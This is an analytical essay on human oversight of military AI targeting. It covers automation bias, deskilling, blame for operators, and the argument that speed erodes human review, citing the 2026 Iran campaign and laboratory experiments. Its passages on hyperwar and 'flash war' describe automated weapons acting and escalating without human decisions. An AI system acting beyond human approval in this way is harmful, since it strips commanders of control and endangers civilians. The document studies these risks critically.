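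Navigators usually started with the simple jobs and moved up, so the senior ones knew the junior ones' work and could catch their mistakes. If software takes over the simple jobs, it also removes the training for the harder ones. An air-defence unit whose juniors never identify aircraft from raw data will eventually have no seniors who can do it. Hutchins also saw a crew fall back on such skills when the ship's gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour. The sailors had to correct the bearings by arithmetic, and after a confused start they settled into a workable, unplanned way of sharing out the sums.

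Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist then at Xerox, studied how people and machines divide up a task by filming people using a photocopier with a computerised help system (*Plans and Situated Actions*, 1987). The system could detect a few actions, such as pressing a button, but not what users said to each other. Users treated each new instruction as a response to what they had just done. When an earlier instruction reappeared, they could not tell whether the machine was ready for the next copy or they had made a mistake.

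Suchman later argued that people draw the boundary between human and machine action through design, routines and the way they describe events. When the analyst presses "accept", for instance, the unit could record that she identified the aircraft or that she did not object to the software's identification. An investigator would read these two records of the same action differently. Suchman did not conclude that people and machines are equals, since they shape each other in different ways.

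In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described *tightly coupled* systems, in which one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, leaving little room for recovery. Perrow argued that if the parts of such a system can also interact in ways that nobody foresaw, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. The air-defence unit became more tightly coupled when it gave up its nine spare analysts, although the software had not changed.

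Relying on one platform has advantages too. Probasco describes the process without Maven as manual and open to error at every stage, from collecting data to granting permission to fire. Replacing several systems with one may remove some of those errors but make a failure of the remaining system more serious. Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents happen, so it cannot show which arrangement is safer.

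### Judgement before the formal decision

By the time a commander approves a target, software and staff may have ruled out most of the alternatives. Suppose software ranks 1,000 possible targets and displays the top 20. The commander can reject all 20 but won't see the other 980 without asking for them. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that people find it hard to choose another course when a system offers only one option or a few. Bode adds that people concerned with the human in the loop tend to focus on the end of the process and neglect earlier work, such as preparing the data.

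Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme, shows why those earlier choices matter. It analysed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to find couriers for terrorist organisations. It gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, because his travel and calls as he met contacts and reported the news resembled a courier's. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that some experts regard this as a failure, while others, including the agency, think the algorithm worked as designed. On either view, the people who decided which patterns were suspicious had influenced the result before any analyst saw his name.

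Advice from software can also make colleagues less effective at checking one another. In the 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term *groupthink* for the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. Suppose three analysts, working independently, each identify 80 percent of aircraft correctly. All three will be wrong about roughly 8 aircraft in 1,000. If they all adopt the label from software that is also right 80 percent of the time, they will all be wrong about 200. The commander sees three analysts agree in both cases, but in the second case their agreement provides no more evidence than the software's label alone.

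Organisations can fall into groupthink without AI. After the inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that tells planners to invite challenge to avoid groupthink. Software could even supply that challenge. A US intelligence research programme called REASON is developing a system that looks for weaknesses and missing evidence in analysts' reports. The concern that AI encourages groupthink is still largely inferred from how groups behave without AI. It is most convincing where everyone sees the software's answer before forming a view.

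### Who takes the blame

A person can have little control over a system and still take most of the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, although it also found systemic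 problems. Elish points to the design of the control room and to managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Certification rules can set the operator up to take the blame before anything goes wrong. Regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found at fault. Elish argues that this happened after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

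Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine led technicians to give patients massive overdoses, and a *New York Times* headline referred to a "Computer Mistake". Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish's cases concern public blame in the United States, not legal liability. A few well-known accidents also cannot show how often operators are blamed for failures they had little control over.

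Commanders could misuse the idea of cognitive offloading to excuse themselves. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) insists that people remain responsible when they delegate to machines, and expects militaries to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems as they do when ships run aground. People can be responsible without operating the controls themselves. The US Navy, for example, instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies this phase more safely than they can.

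The catapult example works because launches are repetitive, the Navy can test them thoroughly, and everyone sees at once whether the aircraft is flying. Choosing targets is different, since a mistaken identification may never be discovered. But Kahn's general point about responsibility still holds, because people decide how many analysts to employ, how quickly they must work, who counts as a target and how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Blaming the system hides those decisions, and blaming the analyst who approved the target can also hide them. An inquiry that takes command responsibility seriously would examine the people who made those decisions as well as the analyst.

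### One agent or two?

Bode argues that military AI creates *distributed agency*, shared between humans and machines, drawing on research that places agency in the relations between people and technologies. Bode therefore wants militaries to treat human-machine teams as new entities. Armed forces usually give people the tasks they do best and machines the rest instead. Bode objects that this treats strengths and weaknesses as fixed, when a new division of work can create new weaknesses, such as the difficulty of watching a machine that rarely fails.

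Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. Testing the operator and the computer separately would not have revealed the problem.

People can depend on a machine and still have judgement of their own. Soldiers using Maven told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and had worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this only because they had their own standard to compare it with. Deskilling also presupposes a separate human ability, because researchers measure it by testing what people can do without the machine. Bode's own recommendations include making sure that humans can still exercise agency, which would make little sense if human and machine agency had merged completely.

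So the claim is more convincing about results than about abilities. A commander who wants to know how often a unit will make mistakes has to test the people and software together, under a realistic workload. But training can still improve the people's own abilities, and Kahn argues that militaries are unusually well placed to provide it because they control how their personnel train and work. Kane and Chaudhry's account of the Pentagon, however, suggests that the department has adopted AI faster than it has prepared for it. Training also can't fully make up for a shortage of staff. If the three air-defence analysts regained their old speed, they could identify 45 aircraft an hour by hand instead of 30, but the unit would still need more analysts or the software to identify the other 315.

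## The argument that speed leaves too little time for human judgement

More analysts would let the air-defence unit check its labels again, provided each label could wait a few minutes. Many writers on AI and war expect such waits to become too costly. Their argument has four premises:

1. The side that acts sooner than its enemy gains an advantage.
2. Machines shorten every step between noticing a target and striking it, except human review.
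3. Review therefore becomes the bottleneck.
4. Rivals who are afraid of falling behind shorten the review or drop it.

If all four hold, people may still have the formal authority to approve a strike but too little time to use it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

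The third premise follows mostly from arithmetic. Suppose a headquarters needs 50 minutes to find a target, identify it and plan a strike, and an officer then needs 10 minutes to review the plan. Halving the review would save 8 percent of the total time. If software cuts the first 50 minutes to one, the officer's review still takes 10 minutes but now looks like the cause of the delay, because halving it would save 45 percent of the 11-minute total.

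### From Boyd's loop to flash war

The first premise owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one sees), deciding and acting. Soldiers call this cycle the *OODA loop*. A force that completes the loop in 10 minutes acts three times while a rival with a 30-minute loop acts once, so the rival keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) adds that each step contains smaller loops, which machines can run in parallel on a scale people cannot match.

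In 2017, Amir Husain, who founded an AI company, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, took Boyd's idea to its limit. They defined *hyperwar* as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop (quoted by the American Security Project). They expect people to give broad instructions while machines make thousands of individual decisions. In an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain left the decision to start a war to people, and thought a person might have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts. He warned that too little human control, too soon, would compromise safety, and that too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy.

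Husain provides better evidence about speed than about judgement. It includes a 2020 contest in which AI beat human F-16 pilots in simulated dogfights. Both sides in a dogfight know who the enemy is, whereas an air-defence analyst's main difficulty is identifying the enemy.

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) describes writers in China's People's Liberation Army who also expected combat to become too fast for the human mind. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Kania suggests that the army's leaders might also rely on AI for a reason that has little to do with speed, which is to bypass subordinates they often distrust and centralise decisions, as they prefer to do. But Kania found no formal Chinese strategy for military AI at the time. In CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), the analyst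 Jacob Stokes said that none of the army's weapons yet appeared to have meaningful autonomy enabled by AI.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about a *flash war*, an accidental and rapid escalation between automated weapons. His article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) compares this risk with stock markets, where trading programs have reacted to one another so quickly that prices collapsed within minutes, as they did in 2010. For example, one side's drones might mistake a rival's evasive manoeuvre for an attack and fire, and the rival's drones might fire back. The fighting could spread before either commander understood what had started it, even though each side's software was working as designed.

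Stock exchanges use "circuit breakers" that automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that war has no good equivalent, because nobody can call a time-out. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nevertheless considers circuit breakers promising for military AI, and Defense One (2015) reported a suggestion that a human in the loop could act as one. But an exchange can stop every trader at once, while a government can stop only its own weapons, which is dangerous if the enemy's keep firing. A human acting as a circuit breaker would also have to notice the escalation in time to stop it.

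In support of the fourth premise, Scharre cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines make bad decisions but faster. Each side may speed up because it expects the other to. Husain argues that AI is much harder to detect and monitor than a nuclear weapon, so even if two governments both wanted to keep human review, neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

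However, mistakes also put a force at a competitive disadvantage, because shooting quickly at the wrong things wastes weapons and may kill its own soldiers. Scharre says that senior US officers mostly want to keep humans in control for this kind of reason, and that it might take several decades for the pace of war to exceed human limits. The fourth premise therefore holds only where the benefit of speed outweighs the harm from the extra errors, or where commanders believe it does.

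### What a thousand targets a day implies

The best-known number used in this argument comes from the 2026 US-Israeli air campaign against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post for the same first-day figure.

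A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is all the time a single officer would have to review each target just before the strike. Ten officers on duty at all times would have about 14 minutes per target. Spending half an hour on each would require 21 officers on duty at all times, and spending two hours would require 84. Over the month, the average was about 430 targets a day, which would give ten officers 33 minutes for each.

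However, planners prepare many targets before a war begins, so the rate of strikes is not the rate of review. Ten reviewers who worked eight hours a day for the 30 days before the first strike could spend 2.4 hours on each of 1,000 targets. Nobody can tell from the number of strikes how much reviewing planners had done in advance. But a building's use can change between the review and the strike. Press reports attribute the strike on the school in Minab partly to outdated intelligence. A second, shorter check just before the strike would catch some of these changes, but it has to fit into the 86 seconds or the 14 minutes.

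The consequences of a hurried review depend on how many errors it misses. If 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors miss 10, and reviewers who catch 20 percent miss 40. The software's error rate would have to fall to 1.25 percent for the second group to miss only 10. At the original 5 percent error rate, a headquarters that reviewed only 300 recommendations and caught 80 percent of the errors would miss 3. If it reviewed 1,000 and caught 20 percent, it would handle about three times as many recommendations but miss about 13 times as many errors.

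These error and catch rates are hypothetical, and the argument depends on the unstated premise that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, give psychological reasons to believe this. Hurried people rely less on analysis and favour the information in front of them over information they would have to find. A recommended target is on the screen, while the fact that would rule it out may be in a file nobody has opened. People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see. These are reasons to think that less time reduces the number of errors caught, but they don't show by how much. A faster review would do little harm if reviewers caught almost as many errors in 14 minutes as in two hours, and more time would not help if they approved everything without looking.

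### Time that is scarce by nature and time made scarce by choice

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish *inherent* scarcity of time, which comes from the threat itself, from *induced* scarcity, which an organisation imposes on its own staff. A nuclear missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch, and the defenders cannot slow it down. In a planned bombing campaign, by contrast, commanders decide how many targets to strike each day. Amoroso and colleagues' example of induced scarcity is Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly felt pressure from superiors to keep pace with software that recommended targets.

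Extra staff can ease the time pressure in a bombing campaign but not in missile defence. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, adding reviewers does not extend the time to decide. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, would exempt defences that must respond without delay.

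A factory will still be there next week, but a mobile missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes. Many targets fall between these extremes. Commanders can use a fast procedure for launchers and still give a factory a long review. If they rush both, their own choice causes the shortage of time for reviewing the factory.

The time pressure in nuclear warning is also partly a choice. Scharre explains that the United States and Russia have both built arsenals that should survive a first strike and allow them to retaliate. Each still has an incentive to launch on warning, before incoming missiles destroy its own in their silos. A government that waited to confirm an explosion would have longer to think but would risk losing much of its arsenal.

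### Whether faster analysis gives people more time

The most hopeful reply to the argument is that if software finishes the analysis sooner, a commander with a fixed deadline has longer to consider the result. Scharre thinks there is a legitimate case for this in nuclear warning, where automation might also make the information more reliable. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a related argument about conventional war, that forces able to handle the increased pace are more likely to stay within the laws of war.

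Amoroso and colleagues answer that someone has to check the software's conclusion, which may use up the time the software saved. Suppose analysing a missile warning takes eight minutes by existing methods and one minute with AI. The country's leader gains four minutes if staff can check the AI's answer in three minutes, but loses three if they need ten. Amoroso and colleagues expect checking to be slow because a good accuracy record cannot show whether the present alarm is one of the software's rare mistakes. The software may also make errors that no human observer would make, and its reasons may be hard to reconstruct.

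They do not estimate how long a check would take, so their argument shows only that the gain could disappear. The time needed depends largely on whether the staff have a quick, independent source of information, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he asked radar operators about missiles that only a satellite system had reported. It also depends on the task. An analyst may need only seconds to see whether there is a tank at the spot the software has marked on a photograph. But if the software has inferred from months of telephone records that a man is a courier, checking that could mean repeating much of the analysis.

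In a bombing campaign, commanders can also use the saved time to hit more targets. A targeting expert told Bloomberg that Maven cut his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the 75 seconds he saved had probably gone to clerical work, so his judgement may not have suffered, but he was not using Maven to think longer about each target.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems primarily to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that officers have very little time to review them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the purpose more favourably in March 2026, saying that AI helped leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. But commanders cannot stay ahead of the enemy if they use all the time AI saves for checking, so faster analysis gives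 people more time to review targets only if someone sets that time aside.

### Whether judgement can move earlier

Another reply is that people can exercise judgement before the fighting, as Husain and Allen's picture of people giving broad instructions suggests. Commanders can decide in advance what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and how much risk to civilians they will accept. In some ways this is better than judging each case under pressure, because officers and lawyers can debate a rule for weeks and test it in exercises, which a reviewer with 86 seconds cannot do. Husain adds that commanders could instruct unmanned weapons to accept more risk to themselves to reduce accidental casualties. Scharre compares the role people would have during the battle to that of a coach on the sidelines, who can change the plan but does not play.

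A rule works well only in situations that its writers foresaw, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create others. People can handle unforeseen situations even when their instructions are vague. Scharre gives the example of an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, which an officer can interpret as events unfold. Scharre is unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as people do.

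Part of the judgement also has to wait for current facts. A commander can decide in January that enemy headquarters are legitimate targets, but someone still has to decide in March whether a particular building is a headquarters. That decision can only be as current as the latest information about the building. If software makes the decision at the last moment, it chooses the building, and humans have approved only the category of target.

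An error in a rule is also repeated each time the rule is applied. If a rule wrongly includes a type of building that makes up 3 percent of a list of 1,000, it causes 30 mistaken strikes, compared with one when an officer misjudges a single building. Feldstein similarly argues that a design flaw in software that combines intelligence into recommendations can easily lead to outsized problems. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make that kind of error faster.

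Judgement made in advance is therefore most useful for questions whose answers stay the same, such as how many civilian deaths a commander will accept for a given kind of target, and least useful for those whose answers can change from day to day, such as who is in a building.

### Defences that already act faster than people

Defenders of automated weapons can point to decades of experience. Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had air and missile defences that can detect and shoot down incoming weapons by themselves once a person has switched on the automatic mode. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles among the US examples. A ship's crew that insisted on approving every shot might not survive a missile attack. So in some situations waiting for a human decision is worse than acting without one, and letting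 these systems fire without approval for each shot has not led to machines running whole wars.

The precedent is limited. Scharre says that forces have not widely used the automatic modes in combat. Patriot units also shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The setting is unusually simple too, because a fast object heading straight for a warship is probably a weapon and the crew can see that the ship is in danger. A reviewer checking a software label on a house in a city has much less evidence.

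Aegis and Patriot also use older, rule-based technology, whereas machine-learning systems can give confident wrong answers when conditions differ from their training data, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out. Maven's image recognition, for example, was trained mainly on footage of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use over Ukraine until the developers added images from there.

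Experience with missile defence supports automatic fire when time is inherently short and the target is easy to recognise. It gives little reason to skip reviewing a bombing list, because strikes on most of the buildings can be delayed.

### Whether faster striking wins wars

Feldstein questions whether the first premise holds for whole wars. He told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory, and that the war in Iran had not supported their theory. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking the US military presence in the region. Sources cited by Axios said Cooper told Washington in July that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. O'Connor recalls similar remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, also judges that strategic air power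 failed against Iran, even with AI.

One war cannot show whether speed brings victory, since nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone. Even if speed did not bring victory, it may have saved lives or destroyed launchers before they could fire. Feldstein's doubt applies most strongly to fixed targets. Striking 13,000 of them would take 13 days at 1,000 a day, or about 30 days at 430 a day. If finishing 17 days earlier does not bring the enemy any closer to giving in, commanders could use those days for review with little military disadvantage.

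The fourth premise survives this doubt, because commanders who believe that speed wins wars will shorten reviews whether or not they are right. They are more likely to discover a mistake if someone examines the results of strikes, which is why Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Such a check can take longer than the seconds available before a strike and still correct the next day's list. But Hudson (2026) objects in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause and allow an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A commander who counts the targets struck every day but learns of the mistakes months later will probably overestimate what speed has gained.

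## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance and time pressure

The argument about speed in war rests on the assumption that hurried reviewers catch fewer of a machine's errors. Psychologists can test this in a laboratory by giving people some wrong advice, measuring how often they accept it, and comparing the results when they have less time. They have run such experiments for more than thirty years, and the earlier ones found plenty of over-reliance even without time limits.

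### Steady machines and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand. They also had to catch any malfunctions that an automatic monitoring routine missed. The percentage of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

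After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. The constant routines included a poor one as well as a good one, which suggests that consistency can make people less watchful even when the machine is mediocre. Operators have more reason to keep checking a machine that changes every ten minutes. An upgrade that makes software more consistent could therefore make its remaining failures harder to catch.

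When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later theory that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. An air-defence analyst might therefore monitor better if she is relieved of her radio log than if she is told to be careful.

Workload may also affect what people learn about a machine. In the experiments behind *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation*, participants classified vessels with an automated aid and had no other task. The paper suggests that busier operators might stop tracking an aid's performance and keep their earlier opinion of it, but the experiments did not test this. If the suggestion is right, an analyst is most likely to miss a drop in the software's accuracy on the nights when traffic is heaviest.

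### A cockpit with a fallible adviser

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making*, measured omission and commission errors separately. Their 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

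Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong directions 65 percent of the time, although their instruments contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

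Students without the aid did better than those who had it on the events where the aid failed. The paper's abstract states more generally that they "out-performed" the students with the aid, and Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gave pilots the same impression. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA that covers the same experiment, also gives the scores for the other 88 events.

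| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave wrong directions | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about 6 where it failed (the 6 is inferred by subtraction), for a net gain of 5. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would raise total scores until it failed on about one event in five. But the total counts every event equally, so an aid could raise it while doing more harm than good, for example by helping a crew report its position more often but making it miss an engine fire.

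The students also underestimated how many events the aid announced, putting the figure at about 81 percent on average when it was 94 percent. They trusted the aid less than its record justified, yet they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Teaching them its true reliability would have raised their trust, so it seems unlikely to reduce over-reliance.

Professional pilots did much the same in another of the group's simulations. Aviation Today reports that during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the crew-alert system issued a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could show them there was no fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine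 running would be safer.

### Prescriptions and mammograms

Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that when people had decision support software in a simulated prescribing task, they spent proportionally less time verifying that a prescription was safe. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more prescribing errors.

Checking did not always help. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites studies in which people opened information that proved the software wrong but still followed the software, an effect called "looking-but-not-seeing". Extra time would do little for such people unless it changed how they read. In the paper's own experiment, participants made both omission and commission errors, and neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected these errors. This result counts against the view that every extra mental demand increases over-reliance.

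According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
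|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance that a radiologist would rate a mammogram correctly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gaps between accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions overstate how much the wrong ones reduced the radiologists' accuracy, because the correct ones had also improved it. The experimenters made up the suggestions but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product, so the results concern how doctors respond to advice they think comes from AI.

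Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and named workload, task complexity and time constraint among the influences on automation bias. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review put more weight on how hard it is to verify the machine's output. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the newer concern that the confident prose of generative AI could make automation bias more common, but none of the clinical studies it identified had tested this directly.

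### When a person and an AI do worse than the better of the two

The cockpit experiment showed that an adviser may still be worth having even if it sometimes misleads people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reported differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the pairs did 0.27 worse on choices between fixed options, such as labelling an aircraft. They did 0.19 better on open-ended work such as writing, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

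The benefit of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same across several tasks.

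| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Some arithmetic supports this. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two was right on about 88 percent of the hotel reviews and 95 percent of the birds, so the right answer was usually available in both tasks. People mostly picked it for the birds but often did not for the reviews.

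Over-reliance cannot make a human-AI pair less accurate than the AI, because a person who copied every answer would match the AI's score, which was 73 percent on the reviews. The pairs scored 69 percent, so people must have changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Giving a person the final decision is the usual safeguard, but it can reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. That is probably true of more tasks now, since AI has improved a great deal since 2023. A commander might still accept lower accuracy to prevent the most serious mistakes.

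The experiments varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. They did not examine time pressure.

### What a countdown clock changes

Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues ran a more detailed test with an AI adviser in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they read a set of rules and a list of symptoms, then chose a medicine. One medicine was best, and another worked but treated fewer of the symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

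Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Participants under time pressure also saw a timer counting down the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. It turned red at zero, but they could keep working.

In the larger of two experiments, AI advice reduced the effect of time pressure on people's scores, but people under time pressure also caught fewer of its mistakes. Each of the 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer or without it. Among those who saw the recommendation with the puzzle, agreement with wrong or second-best advice was 41 percent without the timer and 59 percent with it. Their time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. Their average score, which gave half a point for the second-best medicine, fell from 77 to 74 percent, compared with a fall from 66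 to 51 percent among people with no AI.

At 76 seconds per puzzle, a person solves about 47 puzzles an hour and follows about 8 pieces of wrong or second-best advice. At 41 seconds, those figures rise to about 88 and 21. Output therefore increases by 85 percent, and the amount of poor advice followed increases by more than 160 percent. A headquarters that judged the faster pace by its average score would see almost no deterioration.

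Some of that rise may not be over-reliance. A hurried person might choose the second-best medicine without any help, and Swaroop and colleagues would still count her as agreeing with the AI. Relying more on the AI was also partly sensible, since its recommendations alone would have scored 70 percent and hurried people alone scored 51. Time pressure worsens people's performance but not the AI's, so more reliance is warranted.

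Their smaller experiment did not find a clear effect. Each of its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Participants agreed with poor advice 51 percent of the time without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was probably unclear because people kept up their pace after the timer was removed. They spent only 48 seconds per puzzle in the blocks without it, compared with 76 seconds for people in the larger experiment who never saw a timer. If the same happens at work, people will not automatically return to careful checking when a quiet shift follows a busy one.

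When people had to answer before they saw the advice, the timer had a weaker effect, raising agreement with poor advice from 36 to 44 percent. Cao and colleagues studied only this arrangement, and shortened the time before and after the advice separately. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the results, having less time to study the problem did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, but having less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually made them rely on it less.

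### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied over-reliance on chatbots. They use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to giving it a particular task and staying in charge. They tested for it with reasoning questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

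In their first study, 238 people could open a chatbot beside each of seven questions, and another 121 had no chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence. People opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time.

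People without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0 percent correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people without it.

The 80 percent figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points. People opened the chatbot on 53 percent of these questions. If it affected only those who opened it, it turned about 27 of every 100 of their answers from right to wrong. That effect is large, but it is a third of the 80 percent figure. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the answer a person gave, so they count someone who thought hard about the chatbot's reasoning and failed to find the flaw the same as someone who copied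 it at once.

Their second study gave 228 people a limit of 30 seconds per question and 257 others no limit. The researchers expected the limit to increase reliance on the chatbot, but it mostly did not. Participants opened the chatbot on 49.9 percent of questions with the limit and 53.9 percent without. When they opened it, they followed wrong answers 72 percent of the time with the limit and 75 percent without. They also followed correct answers less often with the limit, 67 percent of the time compared with 80 percent without.

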